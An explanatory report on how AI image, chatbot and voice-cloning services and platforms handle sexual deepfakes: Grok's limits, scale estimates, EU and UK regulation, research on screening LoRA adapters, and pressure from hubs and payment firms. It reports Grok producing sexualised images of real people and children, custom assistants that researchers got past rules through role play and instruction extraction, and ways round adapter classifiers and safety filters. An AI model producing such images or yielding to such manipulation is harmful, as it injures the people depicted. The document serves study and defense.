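In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Nobody had removed the deepfakes by then, though they may date from January or earlier.

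### Why the first limit did so little

The 9 January limit mainly affected publication. Users who didn't pay could no longer have Grok post its pictures in public, but they could still make the same pictures elsewhere with the image editor. Ars Technica pointed out that edits users make without a public request stay out of the public feed.

Suppose users had been making 1,000 of these pictures a day, 600 through the Grok account and 400 by other routes. If the limit blocked 540 of the 600 requests, the account would post only 60 pictures a day, and anyone watching X would see a fall of 90 per cent. But if users took half of the blocked requests to the edit button, they would still be making 730 pictures a day in total, a fall of only 27 per cent.

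Reducing public posts has some value, because a fake posted under a woman's own photograph humiliates her in front of her followers, and others may copy the idea. However, a user can save a picture made in private and later post it or send it to the woman's employer, and she may not find out until much later, if at all.

xAI needed a safeguard that applied on every route to reduce what users could make, such as refusal training or a check directly before or after the image generator. Bouchaud's results suggest that the protections differed between interfaces. Virginia's attorney general, who sued Musk's companies in November, also blames the system instructions. According to the lawsuit, these told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean someone was under age (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

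### Estimates of scale

Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed the Grok account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 85 per cent of the account's pictures, according to *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026). The five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour.

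Two later estimates covered longer periods. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent of the account's posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children, and covered 11 days. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted and sorted them with the help of AI. The CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in the sample and scaled this up to an estimated total of 3,002,712, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

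The CCDH also estimated that 23,338 images sexualised children, which implies about 101 such images in its sample. With a sample count that small, sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The same margin for the 3 million total is only about 1 per cent. Neither range accounts for misclassified images.

The CCDH did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* noted. Some of the 3 million pictures may therefore show invented people, or users who edited photographs of themselves. The OECD incident record *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) calls them all deepfakes, which goes further than the evidence.

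The New York Times, the CCDH and Oh counted pictures posted publicly by the Grok account. Posting slowed after the paid limit but did not stop, according to *Millions of Sexualized Images on X in Days, New Estimates Suggest* (2026). Counts of public posts cannot show how much of that drop came from users moving to the edit button or the separate app.

### Charging users in order to identify them

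xAI restricted image features to subscribers to stop anonymous users from abusing them, Kapoor reported. A subscriber has a payment card on file, which makes it easier to find out who requested a picture.

Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods. He also objected that identifying users helps only after someone has made the image. Ashley St Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, had been a target herself and said that many of the accounts responsible were already verified. The British prime minister's spokesperson said that X had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service".

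The limit also didn't achieve its aim, because it applied to only one interface. Someone with a free account could use the edit button without giving X a payment card.

xAI did later pursue some users. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of making CSAM with Grok, its first such case, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. By late November it had brought at least three federal lawsuits of this kind. The company can evidently identify some offenders, and the prospect of a lawsuit may deter others. Meanwhile, several people are suing over naked images that they say Grok made from their childhood photographs, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, reported.

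### Blocking by location

Geoblocking lets a company obey one country's law without applying the same rule everywhere. A service usually estimates a user's location from their IP address, so a VPN can make the user appear to be in another country. The company also has to work out where each kind of picture is illegal.

Another problem is that the geoblock depends on where the user is, but the real person shown in a fake image may live somewhere else. A user in a country with no such law could make a fake image of a British woman and post it on X, where her neighbours could see it.

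Governments can impose blocks of their own. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. These blocks didn't depend on X's reading of the law, but they also cut off people who used Grok for harmless purposes. Governments lifted some of the blocks after the company introduced safety measures, according to the OECD record.

### What regulators could reach

Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. In February it said the investigation excluded xAI because the Act limits what it can do about images created by standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported. The Act does treat AI images shared on a social network as user content. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled a fake image posted there, but had much less power over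 the separate app that might have made it.

In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding about Grok as of 14 October. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission began its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The case was still pending on 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) pointed out that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Vergnolle found that the companies offer Grok in three variants and argues that X should have assessed it because it is either part of X's service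 or a related system. Otherwise, a platform could leave a risky feature out of its assessment by treating it as a separate product.

Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that X's January statements misled the public because people could still make these images with the separate app and website. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that explicit images of real people made without consent have no place on X or in Grok, and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. The court may have to decide whether a promise about one interface can mislead people about the whole product.

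### Whom the EU nudification ban binds

Nudification apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. The EU has banned such tools since 2 December 2026 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

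The ban applies to providers when they put a system on the market or into service. It forbids systems intended to make this material. It also forbids a general image tool if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly use the tool to make such material without significant technical changes. Providers can use safeguards at several stages, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. After release, they must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

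A rule for one interface is therefore unlikely to be enough. If people could reliably make nude fakes of real women on Grok.com, blocking such images on the Grok account would do little to help the provider's case. For open-weight models, what corrections are reasonable under the regulation depends partly on how the model is released.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to make the forbidden material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so criminal law would normally apply to a pupil who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photograph. Once the picture is on a social network, the platform's duties come mainly from the DSA.

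The ban is also narrower than X's January rule in one respect. It does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures of adults that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, so it usually would not cover an edit that puts a woman in an ordinary bikini. Many of the images in the January estimates may therefore not have violated the ban, even if they broke other laws.

Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reported that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (The Brussels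 Times, 2026) reported that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week before the ban that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

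## Models, characters and voices made by users

X and xAI owned Grok's image editor, so they could change it for everyone at once. Many services also let users build and share parts of the product, such as adapters, chatbot characters and cloned voices.

Anyone reviewing a user-made asset such as an adapter has to predict what other people will do with it, whereas a post stays as its author published it. For example, if a moderator approves an adapter that reproduces a town councillor's face, and 500 people each make 20 pictures with it, that one decision leads to 10,000 pictures the moderator has never seen.

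Companies often keep characters and cloned voices on their own servers and can switch them off, but they cannot switch off adapters that users have downloaded.

### How an adapter works

An uploader supplies an adapter, which is a file of changes to a model's weights, usually with a name, a description, tags and sample pictures. The description may give a trigger word, which users type in a prompt to generate the adapter's subject.

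An image model contains many matrices, or tables of weights, and makes a picture by repeatedly multiplying numbers by them. Ordinary retraining could change every entry in a matrix W. Low-rank adaptation, which gives LoRA its name, leaves W alone and learns two much smaller matrices, B and A. The adapted model uses W + ΔW, where

ΔW = BA

For example, if B is the column (0.3, 0, 0.4) and A is the row (1, 2, 0), multiplying each number in B by the row A gives a ΔW with the rows (0.3, 0.6, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.8, 0).

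A determines which inputs set off the change, and B determines what the adapter adds. For the input (1, 1, 5), A gives 1×1 + 2×1 + 0×5 = 3, so the adapter adds three times B, or (0.9, 0, 1.2), to the result. For the input (0, 0, 5), A gives 0 and the adapter adds nothing. In an adapter for the councillor's likeness, A would respond to her trigger word and B would make the picture look more like her.

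The adapter here is only slightly smaller than the full matrix, with six numbers instead of nine, but the difference grows quickly with the size of the matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 (eight columns in B and eight rows in A) needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A typical adapter for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about 25 MB, compared with about 5 GB for the whole model, according to *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025). *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports that making an adapter that imitates a real person can take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes.

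### What a model hub can see

An adapter file does not contain the pictures it was trained on, so model hubs, the sites where people share models and adapters, depend heavily on what uploaders tell them. Yuan and colleagues found that Civitai, one of the largest hubs, relied mainly on information from uploaders to identify adult material and real people.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a July 2026 study by Africa, Heine and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examined how much the descriptions and file metadata of image adapters reveal. The researchers collected both for 63,288 adapters on one large hub. About 21 per cent came from a training program that keeps detailed records, including information about the training images and how often each trigger word appeared. Another 45 per cent came from a program that records little more than the base model, the length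 of training and one trigger word. The rest varied.

Of the 13,224 adapters with detailed records, only 22 combined two signs that someone might have deliberately hidden the subject. This is weak evidence that hiding is rare, because anyone hiding an adapter's purpose has good reason to leave out the records.

Counts of adapters that imitate real people can also miss those that aren't labelled as such. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 Civitai assets, or about 15 per cent, carried a flag for real people. Hawkins and colleagues collected everything tagged "Celebrity" and counted almost 35,000 adapters, 96 per cent of which targeted women. That method would miss an adapter of a private person if it had an innocent name and no such tag.

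### Testing an adapter by making pictures

Yuan and colleagues explain why testing an adapter by trying some prompts and looking at the results often fails. The reviewer may not know the trigger word, and software trained to recognise people in photographs can do badly on generated pictures. Finding a prompt that works can also take hundreds of attempts for a single model.

Testing a model by trying to generate CSAM may be a crime. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out that several jurisdictions, including the United States, prohibit such attempts, whatever their purpose and whether or not they succeed. Civitai has altered the model behind its own web-based image generator to prevent such images, but according to the paper, it still relies on users and outsiders to notify it of harmful models.

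Yuan and colleagues developed a test that checks whether an adapter has learned a chosen concept, without generating any images. An image model starts with random noise and removes it in steps. The prompt matters most in the early steps, so the researchers compared how the adapted model and its base model handled material related to the concept in the later ones. A large difference suggests that the adapter has learned the concept. On 320 models they trained themselves and 690 from Civitai, the test was over 90 per cent accurate and 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods.

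A reviewer has to choose which concept to look for before checking an upload. A hub could check every upload for a list of 200 film stars and still miss one based on a councillor.

### Screening the weights

Africa and colleagues tried to identify an adapter's subject from its weights, without running the model. In the small example above, everything the adapter adds is a multiple of B. Scaling B to a length of 1 gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which would stay the same if someone doubled every number in ΔW. Real adapters use several directions, so the researchers took the strongest one from each of a set of layers, joined them into one long list called u₁, and trained simple classifiers on it.

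The researchers could not lawfully make illegal adapters to study, so they used harmless stand-ins. They trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of children, youths and adults, and a classifier told the three groups apart with an AUROC of 0.993. On a wider set of 957 adapters in seven categories, including birds, textures and the faces, the best classifier reached 0.976.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen adapter of the kind being sought higher than a randomly chosen adapter of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two child-face adapters score 0.9 and 0.6 and two adult-face adapters score 0.7 and 0.2, the child-face adapter scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. For more than two groups, the researchers compared each group with all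 the others and averaged the results.

A hub would still have to choose a score at which to act, and AUROC doesn't give the miss rate or false alarm rate at that score. In a more practical test, the age classifier did not confidently assign an age group to any of 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes.

The researchers also trained adapters to show a person of a particular age only when the prompt contained a trigger word. This lowered the AUROC for age from 1.00 to 0.83, but the AUROC for the child group was still 0.96. Adding noise to the weights or storing them at lower precision made little difference. Two other evasion methods were moderately effective, and the researchers withheld the details.

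The main limitation is the choice of stand-in. An adapter of a child's face might be meant for a picture book. The combination of children and sexual content makes an adapter illegal, and the researchers never tested that combination. Each of their adapters also had a single subject, while real ones may mix several.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested their method on real illegal adapters, which remained with authorised bodies. They feed random noise into the adapted model and record its internal activity, without turning the result into a picture. Their classifier caught all the illegal adapters for three base models, but there were only 18, 34 and 74 adapters for the respective models. With a sample of 18, even a check that missed 15 per cent of such adapters would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 18.

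The classifier's false alarm rate was highest for the base model FLUX, where it flagged 4.21 per cent of adapters without sexual content. At that rate, 100,000 harmless uploads would produce about 4,200 false alarms, and a reviewer could not lawfully check them by generating a test image. The classifier also flagged some adult adapters, although the researchers suspect that a few of these had been trained on abuse images.

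Africa and colleagues compared the two methods on harmless adapters. Their own method did better on age, and the noise method did slightly better on the seven-category test. Combining the two methods gave an AUROC of up to 0.995, so a hub with enough computing power has reason to use both.

### Finding a subject that nobody disclosed

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, study adapters whose subject the reviewer doesn't know. Their October method starts with the inputs that activate the adapter most strongly, the role that A plays in the small example. Without generating any images, it combines words and word fragments into prompts and keeps those that best match these inputs. It then generates images from a shortlist, with and without the adapter, and looks for a prompt whose adapter images are consistent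 with one another and different from the base model's.

The researchers measured how far the pictures were from the adapter's true subject, where 0 is a perfect match. Their method averaged 0.114, compared with 0.383 for the best competing method that also had no hints. When they asked whether each adapter contained its real subject or a particular wrong one, 98 per cent of the answers were correct.

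Meaningless trigger words made the search harder. In matched tests, the average distance rose from 0.129 with readable names to 0.252 with meaningless strings, close to the 0.3 the researchers set as the limit for a match. They warn that a failed search does not show that an adapter is harmless. They tested only two older families of image model, while FLUX accounted for 68.7 per cent of the adapters in the UK institute's survey.

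| Method | What the reviewer needs | Makes pictures? | Use on suspected CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying prompts | Prompts that bring out the subject | Yes | Illegal in several jurisdictions |
| Yuan and colleagues | A named concept and example images | No | Would require illegal examples |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | Known harmful adapters to learn from | No | Tested on a small number of real adapters |
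| Africa and colleagues | Harmless stand-ins to learn from | No | Not tested on real adapters |
| Qiu and colleagues | The adapter and its base model | Yes, from a shortlist | Same legal problem as trying prompts |

### What people pay for on Civitai

Civitai lets users offer a reward, called a bounty, to anyone who makes what they want. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. They counted a request as adult if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R or higher. They used a language model to sort the remaining requests by theme and to search the text of the adult ones for mentions of real people. A person then checked every request the model identified as a deepfake.

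Users requested adapters most often, with 2,984 requests, about twice as many as for finished images. Adult material made up 48 per cent of all requests and had passed half of the weekly total by September 2024. The average reward for it was only about $6.

The researchers found 323 requests for real people, 289 of them women and 31 men. Only 24 requests were openly sexual. That number may understate the risk, because someone who pays for an adapter of an actress in ordinary clothes can later use it to make other kinds of pictures.

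Civitai put a notice on some requests to depict real people, allowing only non-commercial, non-sexual images and explaining how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6 per cent of the non-sexual requests but only 58.3 per cent of the sexual ones, which most clearly broke the rule. The second figure comes from 24 requests, so about ten lacked the notice.

In August 2024, Civitai banned all bounties for real people, and in May 2025 it extended the ban to the whole site. Ghosh and colleagues report that some of these requests were still on the site when they wrote their paper. In four cases, the request was supposedly for a picture of the user or the user's spouse. Civitai had no procedure for confirming this, and the person shown could not independently confirm consent.

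Requests are evidence of demand, but the study did not track how people used the finished adapters. In the study, the most active fifth of users who requested deepfakes posted 56 per cent of those requests, so a hub could start by looking at repeat requesters.

### Characters and custom assistants

The maker of a chatbot character usually writes a description of how it should behave and leaves the underlying model unchanged. On Character.AI, some makers also use light retraining, according to *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025). *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) reports 18 million characters on the site. Characters there are public by default and can represent real people, such as Elon Musk.

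A company can read a character's description before publishing it, but the conversation also depends on what other users type. Someone might create a character based on a real councillor and describe her as a cheerful woman who likes talking about parking. Another user could then ask the character about bribes and get an invented confession. A name filter might flag the character, but the company would have to check the conversation itself to find the confession.

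There is more evidence on custom GPTs, assistants that people build on OpenAI's models and publish in its GPT Store. A maker can supply standing instructions, files for the assistant to consult and connections to outside services. OpenAI uses software and people to review each assistant before publication. Outsiders can see an assistant's name, description and usage figures, but not its instructions or files, so an independent auditor has to test it by asking it questions.

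In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested 782 assistants, which they found by searching the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework". They put five direct requests to each assistant and used a language model to judge the answers. At least one answer broke OpenAI's rules for 58.7 per cent of the assistants. The share was 98.0 per cent for romantic assistants, which OpenAI prohibited, about two-thirds for academic assistants and 7.4 per cent for cybersecurity assistants.

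The researchers deliberately looked in areas likely to cause problems, so the overall figure doesn't apply to the whole store. It also doesn't mean that most answers broke the rules, since an assistant that broke them in 16 per cent of its answers would have about a 58 per cent chance of failing a five-question test.

When the researchers gave the same requests to uncustomised GPT-4 and GPT-4o, they found that most of the violations came from the underlying models. Customisation tended to strengthen the models' existing behaviour. One popular assistant, advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked.

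OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds* (2026) says that the researchers reported the violations to OpenAI and that some of the assistants disappeared from the store. Removing an assistant makes sense when its stated purpose breaks the rules, as with a virtual girlfriend. Removal does little about essay writing, because other assistants use the same model. OpenAI would have to change the model or check its answers to fix that across all assistants.

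*Unsafe by Design* examined whether attackers could exploit custom GPTs, for example through role play or by getting them to reveal their instructions. Over 95 per cent of the 14,904 assistants studied lacked adequate protection. An assistant can therefore follow every rule in ordinary use and still be easy to manipulate.

Assistants that connect to outside services send some data where OpenAI cannot see it. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (2025) found that OpenAI requires makers to link to a privacy policy for each service but does not review what the policy says. The researchers could open a policy for 92 of 109 outside domains, and one assistant's link was a placeholder address.

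### Consent checks for cloned voices

To clone a voice, a user uploads or makes a recording, and the service builds a voice from it that can read any text. The service can analyse the sound, but a clear recording of the councillor could come from her own microphone or from a video of a council meeting.

Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked testers to tick a box saying they had permission. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reported that the testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee.

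Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reported that testers easily got past this with recorded audio. Descript asked for a spoken consent statement, which ordinary recordings of a person are unlikely to contain. NBC Miami called this "somewhat effective", since the main way to fake the statement was to clone the voice with another service. Descript's check therefore depends partly on whether other services prevent cloning without consent.

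ElevenLabs partnered with the detection company Reality Defender around the time of the Consumer Reports findings, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Detection can help someone who receives a suspicious call, but it doesn't establish whether the person whose voice was cloned agreed to it.

A newer Turkish voice generator, described in its developer's report *Alania-2* (2026), uses different checks for different products. "Instant" clones require only a statement of consent, which the company stores with the voice. For "professional" clones, the speaker must also read aloud live, and software checks that the voice matches. The developer acknowledges that the user's statement is the only safeguard against misuse of instant clones. It does not yet watermark the audio and has no special policy for public figures beyond requiring consent.

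The company deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training, so it could not examine the recording behind the clone if the councillor complained a month later. A live match also can't show what the speaker agreed to. An actor might approve a clone for one audiobook and later hear it in an advertisement.

*Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (The News International, 2026) reported that more than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, asked the British government for legal protection in August 2026. The campaign, Save Our Voices Now (2026), wants the law to give people ownership of their voices and to make AI developers prove consent. Under such a law, a company that had required only a ticked box would have little evidence if the speaker denied giving permission.

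## Hosting sites, app stores and payment firms

Once someone downloads an adapter or saves a picture, the developer of the original model can do little about it. Other companies may still be able to act, because model hubs store the files, app stores distribute programs that use them, social platforms publish the results, and payment firms move the money. Each can withdraw its service, although none can delete what people have already saved.

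Suppose someone uploads an adapter that imitates the town councillor's face, and other people use it to make fake pictures of her.

| Who could act | What they can see | What they can do | What stays available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | The adapter's file, name, description and sample pictures | Delete it, restrict access or leave it out of search results | Downloaded copies and copies on other hubs |
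| Company that runs the adapter for customers through an API | Each request and picture | Refuse requests or drop the adapter | The same adapter on home computers |
| Social platform | The post and the account | Remove, label or limit the post | Copies posted elsewhere |
| App store | The app and complaints about it | Reject or remove the app | Websites that do the same thing |
| Payment firm | The business and its transactions | Refuse to handle payments | Free use and other ways to pay |
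| Domain-name company | The web address | Suspend the address | The files, which the owner can move to a new address |

A hub can delete one adapter without affecting the others. A payment firm knows that a site sells credits for making images, but not which adapter a customer used, so it has to cut off the whole site or press the site to change its rules. This can be very effective. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest site for AI-generated pornography closed in May 2025 after it lost a critical service provider.

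### Models as content and as tools

Model hubs moderate uploads from the public, as social networks do. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Gorwa and Veale explain why models are harder to judge than posts. A model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training data, so a hub may be hosting copyrighted or illegal material that nobody can see by looking at the file. A model is also a tool that people can use in ways its maker never planned, so a moderator has to predict those uses, as with adapters. Deleting the model also takes it away from people who use it harmlessly.

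Hugging Face had to make such a decision in the summer of 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher and popular YouTuber, had trained an open language model, which he called GPT-4chan, on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He used the model to run a bot that posted more than 30,000 messages there, and he uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in a browser. One student entered a sentence about climate change, and the model produced an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

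Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version and one-click deployment. That would have kept out people who couldn't run a model themselves, while leaving it available to researchers who build hate speech detectors. The staff eventually blocked access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool". Kilcher had already run the bot himself, so the block could only limit what other people did next.

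Gorwa and Veale found that neither the laws on online platforms nor the laws on AI clearly covered model hubs, so the hubs were mostly writing their own rules. Some hubs promoted licences that forbid certain uses, restricted access to risky models or scanned uploads automatically. Gorwa and Veale consider these practices important but limited.

### Counting what people advertise openly

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) indicates how much material such rules would have to cover. In data from October 2022 to May 2026, it found that eight hubs had 23,947 listings for image models and adapters advertised for uses the hubs prohibit or restrict. Nearly all of them, 22,806, were adapters.

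The researchers took 99 search terms from the published policies of seven of the hubs. The eighth, an archive, publishes none. Searches for these terms found 42,906 candidate models and adapters. The researchers then used GPT-5 to check each listing's title, tags, description and sample material. The first check kept the 28,948 that generate images from text, and the second assessed whether each of those listings advertised a restricted use.

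Two experts checked a random sample of 500 from each step. In the first step, GPT-5 made no false matches and found about 90 per cent of the text-to-image models. In the second, about 88 per cent of its flags were correct, and it found about 94 per cent of the uses that the experts flagged.

The listings outnumber the distinct models because Wang and colleagues counted each version and each copy on another hub separately. They included a use if any of the seven hubs restricted it, so many of the listings break no rule on the hub where they appear. The largest category, sexualised poses, camera angles and props, has 17,499 listings, but only three of the hubs restrict it. More than a third of all listings involve intellectual property, such as well-known characters. The most serious categories are much smaller, with 1,105 listings for sexual content involving minors and 935 for likenesses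 of real people.

To check whether the advertisements were accurate, the researchers gave harmful prompts to 170 of the models and adapters and had another AI model rate the pictures from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. On prompts that matched the advertised use, the pictures averaged 3.42, or 3.49 with trigger words, compared with 3.07 for the general-purpose base models. The adapters made the output more harmful, but the base models could already produce a good deal of harmful material and still could if every adapter were deleted. We can learn little about likenesses from these averages. A base model has probably never learned the councillor's face, so the adapter could matter much more in her case.

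Wang and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound because their keyword search, like the earlier counts on Civitai, finds only models that people advertise openly. To find hidden models, hubs would need other methods, such as screening adapter weights, which the UK AI Security Institute has tested.

Searches can also return harmless models. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face that matched terms common in listings for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material. One of the terms was "realistic", which could also describe an adapter that draws trees, so the figure estimates how many listings deserve a closer look.

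### Where the copies are

Deleting a model from one hub achieves little if another hub has already copied it. Wang and colleagues found that 9,760 of the listings they studied, or 40.76 per cent, had been copied from another hub. Most of these were on the archive, whose 8,318 listings are all copies. On the other seven hubs, 1,442 of 15,629 listings were copies, or about 9 per cent.

The archive began as a way to preserve models that other hubs removed, and it has no published procedure for requesting removal. Civitai had already banned 997 of the models listed there, but all of them were still publicly accessible. They made up 11.99 per cent of the archive's listings and about 4 per cent of all listings in the study.

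The archive works mainly as an index and depends heavily on Hugging Face, which does have rules. The researchers traced links from 2,099 of the archive's listings to 3,820 files on Hugging Face. Only 424 accounts had uploaded these files, so Hugging Face could review a large part of this material by checking those accounts. It relies heavily on reports from visitors, but about 80 per cent of the storage pages for these files had a missing or empty description, and visitors have no reason to report a file that isn't explained.

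Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share the hashes of models they have banned. A hash would identify an exact copy of the councillor's adapter under any name, but not a version that someone had trained further. Hubs would also have to share their reason for removing each file, because their rules differ. For example, a hub that permits adult cartoons would have no reason to delete a model that another hub banned for producing them.

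Some companies also sell access to some of these models through an API, so customers can use them without downloading anything or owning a powerful computer. The researchers looked at two such companies and matched 3,930 entries in their catalogues to listings in the study, all but two of them at one company. Neither company publishes usage figures, so nobody outside the companies knows how many images people make this way.

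Commercial APIs make harmful models easier to use, but they also give a host the chance to check every picture before sending it. Someone who downloads the same model usually gets no such check. Only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in the study came with a widely used safety filter, and the listings for eight of those explained how to turn it off.

### Civitai in the spring of 2025

Civitai tightened its rules twice within about a month, and payment firms played a part both times. In April it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, along with hypnosis and firearms pointed at people. It also stopped users from earning money from likenesses of real people and made those likenesses harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Such delisting deters people who are browsing, but anyone with the link can still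 open the page.

Civitai lost card payments despite these changes. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that card payments would stop on 23 May, after which users could not buy the site's credits or start new memberships.

On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, however innocent, including fan art of film characters who look like the actor. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called this a requirement for continuing talks with specialist payment firms. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which had become US law that week. Neither law banned an ordinary adapter for generating an actor's face, so the payment firms' condition went further than either law.

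Civitai gave uploaders short notice before it deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face. The uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity would not find them. People found them through a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, old address or hash and get a link to the new copy. Hugging Face could not have solved this by delisting the models, because people were not using its search to find them.

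It was also unclear whether Hugging Face's rules covered the models. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse*, the models violated the site's ban on sexual content created without consent. 404 Media pointed out that the policy did not explicitly forbid models of real people, and that these models make sexual pictures only when someone asks for them. Two of the models imitated Vladimir Putin, and people might want to use them to mock him. Hugging Face had to apply a rule about content to tools, which is the difficulty Gorwa and Veale described.

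The ban probably reduced access. 404 Media found about a tenth as many models on Hugging Face as Civitai had deleted, and newcomers had to know about the separate index to find them. Other models may have gone to places where nobody counted them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* notes that the ban could not affect models that people keep on their own computers or share privately.

Wang and colleagues found signs of an earlier move to the archive. About 79 per cent of the archive's April 2025 listings in their study came from Civitai and appeared on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first change. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that people were reacting to the new rules. On Civitai itself, the number of new listings for restricted uses hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

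Tensor.Art, another model hub under similar pressure, temporarily restricted pornographic models and celebrity likenesses, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. In October 2025, Civitai announced a separate site that accepted cards and was limited to safe-for-work material (Civitai, 2025). Users could still make adult pictures on the main site with a different kind of credit. The payment firms had changed how people paid for adult material and got real people's likenesses removed, but they had not ended Civitai's adult business.

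### App stores and websites

Apple and Google can reject a nudification app before anyone installs it, or remove it from their stores later, but a reviewer has to recognise what the app is for. Its maker may describe it as a photo editor. If the editing happens on the maker's own servers, the maker can also change what the app produces after approval. The store would then have to rely on complaints or repeat its tests to find the change.

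Removing an app from a store also does not affect its website. If Apple had withdrawn the Grok app in January, iPhone users could still have opened Grok.com in a browser. The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US group that campaigned for the Act. Even if an app store had refused every app on his phone, he could still have used the web-based models.

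The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent and requires platforms to remove them, but it does not regulate which apps the app stores may offer.

### The 48-hour removal duty

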